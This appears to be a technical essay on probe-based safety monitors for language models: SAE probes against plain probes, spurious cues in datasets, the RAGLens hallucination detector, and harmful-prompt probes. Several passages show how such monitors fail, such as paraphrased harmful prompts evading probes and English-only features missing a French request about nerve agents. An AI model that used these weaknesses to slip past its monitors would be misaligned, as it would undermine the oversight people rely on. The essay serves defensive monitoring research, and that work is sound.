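Someone choosing between methods picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, a separate set of labelled examples. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. They would pick the SAE probe, and their test AUC would be 0.02 lower than with the baseline.

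Under normal conditions, this rule selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions, and the results were similar on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

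An earlier post by the paper's two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, was more optimistic. It reported that SAE probes won in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and by wider margins when many labels were wrong. But when the team had to choose a method from validation data, they could not reliably predict where the SAE probes would win.

SAE probes also generally did worse than plain logistic regression on shifted data. One might have expected the opposite, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up incidental patterns than one with thousands of unnamed weights. The team tested this on eight tasks, using only Gemma, and shifted the data by, for example, translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

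A commenter on the researchers' later post objected that the study used the same layer for every task. If a model does not represent a concept cleanly at that layer, a baseline can still combine many weak signals, while a probe limited to a few features cannot. Someone replied that this was a fair point but probably made little difference.

### Why features had looked better before

Bricken and colleagues found SAE features about as accurate as raw activations, or slightly more accurate. One of the two explanations Kantamneni and colleagues offer for the disagreement is that the bioweapons data may be an exception, since SAE probes on the last token won on 2.2% of their own datasets. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without the data.

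The raw probe was also a weak baseline. Anthropic used maximum pooling for both classifiers. This makes sense for a feature, because its highest activity shows whether the concept appeared anywhere in the prompt. A single raw activation doesn't correspond to a concept in this way. Taking each activation's maximum separately can combine the first activation's value at the third token with the second activation's value at the fortieth, so the resulting list doesn't describe any one token.

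To test this explanation, the team used 60 of the datasets. With maximum pooling, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time. The team then gave the baseline a better way to use the whole text:

score = Σ a_t · (v · x_t), with each weight a_t proportional to e^(q · x_t)

Here x_t is the list of activations at token t. Training finds q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines what the probe measures at each token. With this baseline available, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. Much of their apparent advantage came from using the whole text rather than from the features.

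Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion on tasks close to monitoring, including detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic language. They summed each feature's activity over all tokens, recorded 1 if the total exceeded 1 and 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the results for all features. This classifier beat word counts and a plain probe, but the plain probe was again a weak baseline because it used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same on-or-off conversion, it made their SAE probes worse. Prompt length could also influence many features at once, as with maximum pooling.

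### Full stops, strings of numbers and wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for flaws in the datasets by testing features one at a time and taking the best predictor for each dataset. GPT-4o then described that feature. If a feature does well on a task unrelated to its description, the dataset may contain a spurious cue.

The task in one dataset was to tell texts by people from texts by ChatGPT. The best feature had an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The team looked at the last token of every text and found that AI text more often ended in a full stop and human text in a space. A detector that relies on this incidental difference could do well on the dataset's own test examples but fail once someone trims the spaces.

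For headlines from the Obama years, the best feature had an AUC of 0.78 and was described as "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". The team suspects a spurious cue but did not trace it to anything in the headlines, so it remains unconfirmed. The description could also be wrong. GPT-4o described the punctuation feature as "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but it responded to full stops, which was clear only from the texts that activated it.

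Text length was a cue in other datasets. One feature, supposedly for mathematical or programming notation, had an AUC of about 0.99 on three tasks of sorting news articles by topic. The team concluded that the feature was separating the articles by length.

In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the problem was instead wrong labels. A feature that responds to ungrammatical text had an AUC of 0.76, and many of its apparent errors were sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from about 25% of the labels. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, a panel of linguistics students had disagreed with 13%.

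The 25% may be too high. According to the earlier post, the language models had instructions to require correct punctuation, so a missing full stop could make an otherwise acceptable sentence count as wrong. The feature was also sometimes wrong. For example, it was strongly active on "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but grammatical.

On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 features, which did better than logistic regression on raw activations. The researchers attribute this to a single feature being unable to adapt to wrong labels. But on the full set, all three classifiers agreed with the vote about equally often, so the single feature must have done worse than the other two on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

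### Getting the same findings from an ordinary probe

The researchers first thought that only SAE features could have led them to these flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that their supervisor, Neel Nanda, suggested a simple check on the ordinary probe and that they were surprised when it worked. For the AI-text dataset, it had four steps:

1. Train a logistic regression on the raw activations as usual.
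2. Run the language model over general text, in this case 2.8 million tokens from a large public collection called the Pile.
3. Apply the probe's weights to the activations at every token, and average the scores for each distinct token.
4. Read the tokens with the highest averages.

Most of the top ten were punctuation, such as a full stop followed by a quotation mark or bracket, which would have made anyone expecting a detector of AI writing suspicious. For CoLA, the team listed the sentences labelled grammatical that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical. The tobacco sentence was also near the top of this list, and the others were just as clearly ungrammatical.

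This check takes little work and needs no SAE, but it produces one ranking for the whole probe. In an invented example, final punctuation adds as much as 6 to a probe's score and formal vocabulary adds as much as 2. Punctuation would fill the top of the list, and a reader might never reach the formal words. An SAE probe could give the two cues separate coefficients. Kantamneni and colleagues concede this advantage, and Subhash and Josh add that the token list would probably fail for a cue that was only second or third in importance. Features were also much easier to work with because the website Neuronpedia already provides example texts and descriptions for them.

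A team without an SAE could remove the first cue from its data, retrain the probe and make a new list, repeating the process for each cue. The researchers didn't try this. They also didn't plant several cues of different strengths and count how many each method found, which would have shown how much the separate coefficients help. The study shows that an ordinary probe can reveal a dataset's most obvious flaw, but not how the two methods compare on subtler ones.

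### What a name leaves out

Wrong descriptions can mislead anyone who audits a monitor by reading a list of feature names. One feature the team examined identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.99, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A reviewer who saw a large coefficient on that feature in a monitor would look for a bias about scientists.

Another feature has two descriptions because the team used different language models in different experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet connected it with places and attractions, particularly in travel and tourism, while GPT-4o described it as mentions of specific events, activities or items in particular locations. The feature alone separated clickbait headlines from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.97, although neither description would lead a reader to expect this.

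An accurate name for a feature doesn't settle whether the cue is spurious. For a task about recognising questions of cause and effect, the best feature responded to questions, particularly ones that begin with "Why?". Kantamneni and colleagues list it as potentially spurious, but asking why is a large part of what makes a question causal. They call a feature for conspiracy theories a "clever" way to detect fake news, but a real article about a conspiracy theory could activate it too. A reviewer needs a definition of the target, such as the written definition of misbehaviour proposed earlier for monitors, before they can use the name to judge whether a cue is spurious.

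Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, use a toy example to show why language models so often choose the wrong name for an internal feature. Suppose that in some collection of text every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors and a neuron that responds to men would be active on the same sentences, so reading those sentences would not distinguish them. Someone would have to find or write a sentence about a female doctor. Similarly, if a feature is active on harmless prompts that are all formatted, its examples cannot show whether it responds to the formatting or the harmlessness until someone tests it on prompts that have only one of the two.

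### Removing features that look irrelevant

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether feature descriptions are good enough to guide repairs. They chose three tasks on which SAE probes had done badly on shifted data, and took the eight features with the largest d_j for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The instructions told o1 how the data would change and asked it to rank likely spurious cues low. The team then built probes from the top-ranked feature, the top two, and so on up to all eight. If the low-ranked features were spurious cues, probes that left them out should do better on shifted data.

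| Task | Change in AUC on shifted data, from eight features to one |
|---|---|
| Does the text contain the phrase "living room"? | +0.024 |
| Does a passage contain the answer to a question? | +0.052 |
| Is this historical figure a politician? | −0.077 |

The minus sign in the last row is a correction. The paper's text gives the change as an increase but then concludes that the task needs all eight features, and according to its appendix, pruning failed on this task. Only a fall of 0.077 fits both statements. With this correction, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero.

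Cutting eight features to one is also much more drastic than an ordinary repair, which would delete only the one or two features that look wrong. On the politician task, some of the seven discarded features were evidently useful. Deleting fewer features might work better, but the reviewer would still have to decide how many to delete without seeing shifted data.

The two improvements were small compared with the losses the shift had caused. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that spurious cues were not the main reason their SAE probes generalised badly. They suspected that the relevant features were themselves unreliable.

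### The feature that works only in English

This suspicion was easy to check on the "living room" task, where the original texts were in English and the shifted ones were in French. The table shows four of the eight features, with the AUC of each used alone.

| Rank by relevance | Description, shortened | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
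| 3 | Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 7 | Computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 8 | Laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The seventh feature is the sort of cue pruning should remove. It predicted the label well in English, presumably because of an accident in how the texts were collected, but was no better than guessing in French, so it belonged near the bottom of the ranking. But the third feature, whose description sounds relevant, was also no better than guessing in French. The feature with the least relevant description had the highest French AUC of all eight, though its lead over the first feature is too small to mean much with 300 test texts. Kantamneni and colleagues did not investigate further, and suggest that either the description is wrong or the French texts contain a spurious cue of their own.

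The top-ranked feature is the most worrying for a monitor. It separated the English texts perfectly, and its description fits the task. But when the team used GPT-4o to translate "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. A more accurate description would have been "the English phrase 'living room'". The earlier post describes the same problem with a feature for "control group", which had a perfect AUC in English but was inactive on the Spanish, German and French translations. Its researchers attributed this to the SAE's mostly English training data.

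This is a case of the misleading zeros described earlier, which don't produce an odd shape in a curve. If a monitor's feature for "nerve agents" responds only to English, a request about them in French would get the contribution for zero activity. Deleting the feature would make the monitor worse, because the feature is a good signal in English. The remedy is to find features that cover the other languages, or to retrain with different inputs.

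Some sets of features fail less badly. Gallifant and colleagues trained classifiers for toxic language on English text and found that they performed only moderately worse in other languages, though training in the target language was consistently better. Their classifiers used all the features, so others may have compensated for those that respond only to English. Features can also fail when the type of text changes. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found a refusal feature using chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

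### Reading features to clean the data

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAE probes with plain probes on a real monitoring task, detecting harmful requests. They trained on harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. One of the features that best separated the two appeared to respond to question marks, which fits the data because Alpaca contained questions while every HarmBench prompt was an instruction. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and edited the data to remove them.

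This is the same kind of discovery as the academic-formatting cue, but here the team fixed the data before training the final classifiers. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with plain probes alone unless they had read the prompts by hand, though they accept that the token-list check would plausibly have worked.

They then tested the classifiers on prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks and with harmless requests about harmful text, such as a request to put it in capital letters. The plain probe had an AUC of 0.999. Probes with a handful of SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the new prompts, partly because the SAE loses information. A plain probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost only 0.002 in AUC on familiar data, but 0.048 on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the loss on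 the new prompts to 0.039. A comparison on deception, covered in a later section, also favoured plain probes.

Smith and colleagues note that the cleaning also helped the plain probe, so the SAE may have contributed to the probe's excellent result. They do not report the probe's performance on the uncleaned data, so the size of that benefit is unknown. After this work, the team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a debugging tool.

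Their procedure suggests that a readable model can be useful without being the monitor. A team could fit an SAE probe, read it, repair the data and then deploy a plain probe, which is more accurate. The SAE can come from a different model than the one being monitored, because the flaw is in the text. But the deployed probe is still unreadable, so if the cleaning missed a cue, nobody can see it in the weights or remove it by editing a single term.

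Sam Marks, a researcher who has used SAE features to remove known biases from classifiers, argued in a reply that comparing accuracy is a poor way to test whether features are meaningful. Even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better, because a concept such as harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few others. Marks thinks a fairer test is to let people use their understanding to decide which features a classifier may use. The pruning experiment is close to this, but a language model makes the choice instead of a person, and it covers only three tasks. Marks also regards the token-list check as a form of interpretation. If so, its success weakens the case for needing SAEs but supports looking inside a classifier before trusting its test scores.

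## A hallucination detector built as an additive model on internal features

The SAE probes described so far gave each feature a linear effect. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve to each feature instead. Their detector, RAGLens, is an explainable boosting machine that takes a language model's internal features as input, so it is the closest published example of a monitor that someone could audit one curve at a time.

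RAGLens is a hallucination detector for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers from documents supplied with the question. A hallucination here is any claim in the answer that contradicts the documents or goes beyond them, even if it is true.

### How RAGLens scores an answer

1. A language model with fixed weights reads the documents, the question and the answer. RAGLens takes its activations at one layer for every token of the answer.
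2. An SAE turns each token's activations into features. The one for Llama2-7B has 131,072 features, of which 192 are active at any token.
3. Maximum pooling, as in the bioweapons classifier, keeps each feature's highest value in the answer.
4. RAGLens ranks the features by their mutual information with the label, which measures in bits how much a feature's value reduces the uncertainty about whether the answer contains a hallucination. A feature unrelated to the label scores zero.
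5. It keeps the top K′ features, normally 1,000, and fits the boosted curves. Each curve can have at most 32 levels.

RAGLens encodes only the answer, but the documents still affect the features because the language model has read them first.

### Accuracy

The main tests used two datasets, RAGTruth and Dolly. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six language models answer questions, summarise news and describe restaurants and bars from structured data. Annotators then marked the unsupported passages in nearly 18,000 responses. Dolly pairs each question with a document that people have checked for relevance. The tests ran each detector only on answers from the model whose activations it took as input.

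| Model and dataset | RAGLens AUC | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, RAGTruth | 0.841 | 0.746 (ReDeEP) |
| Llama2-7B, Dolly | 0.876 | 0.795 (ReDeEP) |
| Llama2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.896 | 0.850 (ITI) |
| Llama2-13B, Dolly | 0.857 | 0.842 (ReDeEP) |

Both baselines also use the model's internal state. ReDeEP, for example, estimates how much the model relied on the documents and how much on its own memory.

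Xiong and colleagues also changed one part of RAGLens at a time and measured the AUC on each RAGTruth task, using Llama2-7B:

| Version | Summaries | Questions | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves on 1,000 features (RAGLens) | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.845 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.801 |
| Logistic regression on all features | 0.731 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Curves, last token only | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.830 |

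With the same features, fitting curves instead of straight lines raised the score by 0.04 to 0.05. On the restaurant data, though, logistic regression with every feature came within 0.006 of RAGLens. The additive model also outperformed a small neural network and XGBoost, a black-box method that combines decision trees. Interactions between features therefore seem to add little to average accuracy, but they can still hide a flaw, for reasons explained in a later section.

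Accuracy falls gradually as K′ shrinks from 1,024 to 1, and much faster if the features are chosen at random instead of by rank. In the same additive model, raw activations do about as well as SAE features when K′ is large, but SAE features do better when K′ is small, especially on single-task datasets. This fits the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, who found no consistent gain in accuracy from SAE features. The main advantage of SAE features here is that a team can keep fewer terms and might be able to name them.

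### Two curves and their names

The paper shows the curves of two features in a detector built on Llama3.1-8B. The predicted risk rises steadily with the activity of feature 22790, "unsupported numeric/time specifics". This feature is active, for instance, when an answer gives someone's age as 34 and the source mentions no age. Feature 17721, "grounded, high-salience tokens", lowers the risk. It is active on "arrested" in an answer that repeats the source's statement that people "could be arrested on the spot".

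Both directions make sense if the names are right. GPT-5 named each feature after seeing 24 answers, half of them the answers with the highest activity. But Xiong and colleagues told GPT-5 that each feature was "hallucination-related" and asked what kind of hallucination it detects, so a feature that responds to any number or date could easily get the name "unsupported numbers". As a check, they had GPT-5 predict the activity of feature 22790 in 24 new answers from its name alone. The predictions correlated with the real values at 0.67, so the name is informative, but they did not test whether the name "numbers and dates" would have predicted the activity just as well.

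Xiong and colleagues also changed the feature's value while the model was writing. When the source gave no age, the model completed "at the age of" with "25" at a value of 0 and with "an unspecified age" at a value of 20. Raising a feature that predicts hallucination therefore made the answer more faithful. They suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that a detail may be missing. Someone who had seen only the rising curve might have tried to prevent hallucinations by suppressing the feature.

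The best evidence about any feature comes from an appendix in which Xiong and colleagues edited the source and kept the answer fixed. They tested feature 37877, described as "precise numeric spans that aren't grounded in the retrieved passages". In one case, a news article says that eligibility for a military medal goes back to January 1, and the summary adds the year 2021. The feature's activity on the date dropped when the researchers added 2021 to the article, but stayed high when they added 2023 instead. They got the same result with a restaurant's closing time.

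The test is well controlled, because the answer's length, style and subject stay the same and so can't explain the change. But it covers only three hand-picked answers and one feature, whose curve isn't among the two shown in the paper, and the researchers don't report what happened to the detector's overall score. In the third case, about cooking temperatures, the feature also stopped activating when they removed the source. They take this as a sign that it specifically compares answers with sources. It might therefore miss invented numbers when a search returns no documents.

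RAGLens can also point the language model to the suspicious words and ask for a revision. Human annotators found hallucinations in 71% of 45 original answers by Llama2-7B, in 62% of the revisions made after a general warning, and in 56% of those made after a warning that listed the words. The last two figures differ by only three answers, and the study did not test a warning that listed random words.

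### Cues that an audit might find

Xiong and colleagues say that practitioners can use the curves for auditing, but they report no search for spurious cues. One appendix lists eight features with names and examples, and another contains the source edits. The team never removes or redraws a curve for looking wrong.

RAGTruth would be a good place to look for spurious cues. According to Niu and colleagues, 69% of its restaurant descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with about 30% of its answers and summaries. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) tests a rule that labels every restaurant description a hallucination and everything else faithful. On Llama2-7B's responses, the rule had an AUC of 0.712, not far below ReDeEP's 0.746. Within single tasks, a version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on questions,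 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on restaurants. The restaurant task is also easy to detect because its prompts contain JSON data, and a probe on the last token's activations identified those prompts perfectly.

Ranking features by mutual information cannot screen out such a cue, and neither could the selection step that Kantamneni and colleagues used. Suppose half of all answers contain hallucinations, and a feature is active in 40% of those and 10% of the rest. It carries 0.091 bits about the label, whether it responds to invented dates or to restaurants. In RAGTruth itself, a feature that only recognised the restaurant task would carry about 0.10 bits, so it would rank slightly above the invented-dates feature.

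Some of the eight listed features may be spurious cues. Three concern opening hours or amenities, and feature 26530 in Llama2-13B is named for how it "spikes on the outdoor seating phrase". Outdoor seating is one of the fields in the restaurant data and probably rare in the other tasks. Llama2-13B hallucinated in 95% of its restaurant descriptions, so a feature that detects only the phrase would predict the hallucination label well, even when the restaurant has outdoor seating. The labelling rules could strengthen this pattern, because annotators count it as a hallucination if an answer says there is no WiFi, for example, when the data leave that field empty. Changing the outdoor seating field from false to true and rerunning the same answer would show whether the feature responds to the claim being false or only to the phrase.

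The model that wrote the answer is another possible cue. In question answering, hallucination rates run from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). This cannot affect the main comparison, where each detector judged one model's answers. But the scores for single tasks seem to cover all six writers, since the overall RAGTruth score reported alongside them for Llama2-7B is 0.881 instead of 0.841. The counts published by Niu and colleagues are enough to work out what AUC a rule would reach if it ranked the answers in each task by their writer's hallucination rate, without reading them:

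| Task | Writer alone | RAGLens, Llama2-7B | RAGLens, Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Questions | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Restaurants | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

RAGLens does much better than the rule on questions, no better on restaurants, and about the same on summaries. The comparison is rough, because the rule's figures come from the whole dataset and those for RAGLens come from its test portion, where hallucinations are somewhat rarer. The comparison also doesn't show that RAGLens recognises the writers. A writer ranking learned from restaurants would reach about 0.72 on summaries, but RAGLens trained on restaurants scored only 0.54 there, which suggests that it doesn't rely on the writers in any general way. It could still have learned habits that a writer shows only when describing restaurants. Reporting the AUC separately for each writer and task would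 resolve much of this uncertainty without new data.

### Transfer between datasets

Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens on one dataset and tested it on others. AggreFact contains news summaries by older models, and TofuEval contains meeting summaries. The table shows the AUC with Llama2-7B.

| Training data | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
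| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The detector trained on AggreFact scores 0.83 on AggreFact but only 0.53 on RAGTruth, barely better than guessing. With Llama2-13B, it scores 0.47 on RAGTruth. The project's website, *RAGLens* (2026), nevertheless describes the transfer results as evidence of "reusable hallucination cues rather than benchmark-specific heuristics". That is fair for the detector trained on RAGTruth, which scores only 0.03 lower on AggreFact than one trained there. It must have learned something more general than JSON prompts and the writing styles of the six models, since these could hardly have helped it on news summaries by other models.

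The failure in the other direction is consistent with the AggreFact detector having learned cues specific to its dataset, and summary length is a plausible candidate. The portion of AggreFact that the team used mixes summaries from two news collections, CNN/DM and XSum (*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, 2022). *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) found factual errors in 92% of XSum summaries, which are one sentence long, and in 43% of CNN/DM summaries. If the error rates in AggreFact differ in the same direction, a detector could do well there by flagging very short summaries. That cue would be useless or worse on RAGTruth, where longer answers contain more hallucinations.

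A detector without any spurious cues could also fail this test. Features that respond to older summarisers' mistakes may not respond to anything in a restaurant description, and the features that matter there may not have been among the top 1,000. The AggreFact detector also had only 1,236 training summaries for its 1,000 curves, so it probably learned some chance patterns, a problem covered in a later section. Separating these explanations would require reading the curves that contribute most to its errors on RAGTruth, or balancing the two news collections before training. Dubanowska and colleagues trained their own SAE classifier on RAGTruth and got 0.48 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, so poor transfer is not limited to detectors trained on AggreFact.

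### How pooled features can carry length

Maximum pooling could introduce another confounder, answer length. This is an inference from how the pooling works, and Xiong and colleagues do not test for it.

If a feature is active on a share p of tokens, independently of one another, the chance that it is active at least once in an answer of T tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

A feature active on 0.1% of tokens is therefore active at least once in 9.5% of 100-token answers and 39.4% of 500-token answers, even if it has nothing to do with hallucination. This rate is realistic, since the average feature in the Llama2-7B SAE is active on 0.15% of tokens. Xiong and colleagues use the same formula to prove that pooling preserves useful signals. They conclude that a pooled feature carries information about the label only if p differs between hallucinated and faithful answers. But the proof assumes that all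 answers have the same length T. If hallucinated answers tend to be longer, the pooled feature carries information even when p is the same in both groups.

The effect of length on a single feature can be small. Restaurant descriptions in RAGTruth average 159 words and answers to questions average 119. If we treat words as tokens, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens would be active in 14.7% of the descriptions and 11.2% of the answers. Across 1,000 such features, about 147 would be active in a description and 112 in an answer, a gap of more than three standard deviations if the features are independent. The additive model could therefore recover length from many small contributions, even if no individual curve looks wrong.

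The problem may be worse for the version of RAGLens that Xiong and colleagues found most accurate, which uses the values the SAE computes before it sets inactive entries to zero. These values vary from token to token, so every feature's maximum tends to rise slowly with length. For normally distributed values, the maximum averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean over 100 tokens and 3.0 over 500.

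Niu and colleagues found that longer responses generally contain more hallucinations. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-ray descriptions by models that read images, length alone predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.843, and adding three other kinds of information raised this only to 0.858. Length is a weaker predictor in short question answering. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.67 for length with a Llama model, against 0.78 for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own words.

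Part of this association is real, because every extra sentence is another chance to make something up. If each sentence has a 5% chance of being unsupported, 19% of four-sentence answers contain a hallucination, and 40% of ten-sentence answers do. But length doesn't show whether a particular claim has support in the source, so a monitor that relied on it would flag long, careful answers and miss short fabrications.

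Three tests would show how far RAGLens depends on length:

- Compare its AUC with that of length alone, then calculate its AUC among answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for a different detector, dividing the answers into four equal groups by length. The AUC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. It fell to 0.865 for the longest tenth of answers, but there were only 31 of them. The groups need to be narrow, and the longest one in that study ran from 174 to 854 characters.
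- Lengthen faithful answers with further sentences that the source supports. The score should hardly move.
- Take each maximum over the same number of randomly chosen tokens in every answer, retrain, and see how much accuracy drops. Some loss is likely anyway, because the sample may miss the hallucinated words.

The version of RAGLens that used only the last token cannot pick up length through pooling. It scored 0.07 lower than the full version on summaries and questions and 0.02 lower on restaurants, so pooling accounts for a modest part of the accuracy. Some of that part presumably comes from catching the hallucinated words themselves rather than length. The last token's activations could still encode length in other ways, so this comparison only partly tests whether RAGLens relies on length.

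The transfer results also limit how much length can matter. If short summaries are the suspect ones in AggreFact, a detector that mostly measured length on RAGTruth would have done badly on AggreFact, but this one scored 0.80.

### A thousand curves

The full RAGLens model has 1,000 curves, and the paper shows two of them. Looking at each curve for a minute would take about 17 hours. Checking each feature's name against example texts, at ten minutes per feature, would take a month of full-time work.

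In *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble, 2023), the researchers point out that a model with hundreds or thousands of terms is much less transparent than its form suggests. Explainable boosting machines are prone to this because they keep at least one curve for every feature, however useless. The paper's remedy is to fit the model as usual, then give each finished curve f_j a weight β_j and choose the weights by minimising

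prediction error + λ · Σ β_j, with no β_j below zero.

This is an L1 penalty again, so many weights become exactly zero and those curves drop out of the model. The weights also can't be negative, so no curve is turned upside down. On data from 1,822 patients with the nerve disease ALS, the method cut a model from 379 terms to 19 with little change in error, though the researchers chose λ on the same test data they used to measure the error. The method kept all ten pair terms but only nine of the 369 curves, so just over half of the remaining plots were heat maps. The software adds pair terms by default, so anyone auditing a detector like RAGLens should check whether it has any.

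Many of RAGLens's curves could probably be removed too, since its accuracy falls slowly as K′ decreases. Pruning has an advantage over reading only the most important terms of a large model, because the discarded curves no longer affect the score. But pruning keeps whatever predicts the label best, so a strong spurious cue will remain in the model. It may also remove the features for style, length and source that would have revealed such a cue.

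Another approach is to keep the features but read them in a better order. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by the classifier's mistakes. For each feature, it counts how many texts the classifier gets wrong when the feature is active, and in which direction. Five PhD students tried it on a news-topic classifier with 6,144 features. They found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole texts, because they could not tell from snippets whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Most also wanted to see all the features active on a given text, and three were interested in features that tend to be active together.

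For RAGLens, a program could rank the curves by the suspected cues. It would take only the faithful answers and calculate each curve's average contribution for every task, writer and range of lengths. A curve that raises the score of faithful restaurant descriptions, but not of faithful summaries, would go to the top of the list. The program should also add up the contributions of all the curves in each group, to catch cues spread across many curves, such as length.

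## Harmful-prompt, deception and test-awareness probes that follow surface form

Xiong and colleagues built a detector with readable curves but did not search the curves for spurious cues. Researchers have found spurious cues in three other kinds of monitor, which detect harmful prompts, deception and test awareness. These monitors are probes on raw activations, with no named features to read, and the researchers found the cues with controlled test sets. In each case they suspected that a probe was following the form of a text rather than its meaning, wrote or collected texts whose form and meaning did not match, and counted the errors. These results are direct evidence that monitors of language models learn spurious cues. There is less evidence on whether a readout would have revealed the same cues.

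### Harmful prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that here works much like logistic regression. It used the activations at the prompt's last token. They combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts and held out a fifth of the data for testing. Accuracy was above 98% for every model and combination.

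They then tested the probes on prompts from other collections. The table shows the accuracy of two probes on Llama-3.1-8B. Both probes were trained on harmless prompts from the Alpaca collection, but on different harmful prompts.

| Harmful training prompts | New prompts, same sources | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
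| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

The probe caught 7.5% of the HarmBench prompts, all of which are harmful. It also flagged 5.8% of the harmless Dolly prompts, so a threshold that is too high for the new data is unlikely to be the main problem. The equivalent probe on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of the Dolly prompts and only 0.5% of the HarmBench prompts.

The choice of collections may be the cause, although Wang and colleagues do not test this. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas Alpaca, Dolly and HarmBench consist largely of instructions. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful would do well on its own test data but miss nearly all of HarmBench. In the data that Smith and colleagues cleaned, question marks were a sign of harmlessness, so whether the cue suggests harm depends on which collections a team combines.

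To find out how much of the task requires any understanding, Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short sequences of words. Such a classifier computes

score = constant + Σ (count of w) · log(P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)),

where w is a word or sequence and each probability is its share of the text in that class. The accuracy of these classifiers ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Vocabulary and phrasing are therefore enough to separate the collections, but this doesn't prove that the probes used them.

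The rewriting experiments are better evidence that the probes follow surface form. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, classified only 20.6% of the AdvBench rewrites as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites to remove the original phrasing, the probe classified 96.0% as harmless. Across three models and eight dataset combinations, the rate before paraphrasing was between 8% and 37%.

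Some of the rewrites are strange sentences. The instructions were to use substitutes that sound or look like the original words, and included "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". This oddness could account for some of the false alarms. Paraphrasing the harmful originals would also have been useful, since it would show directly how many harmful requests get past the probe when reworded.

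Individual words can also mislead the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". Switching to logistic regression or a small neural network did not fix the problem with the rewrites, and changing the layer did not fix the one with new collections. A probe on Llama's first layer, where the model has done little processing, was already 97.9% accurate on familiar data but caught only 23.3% of AdvBench.

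When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly whether a prompt was safe, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models can evidently tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, at least on the original prompts, but the probes did not learn to use whatever the models rely on.

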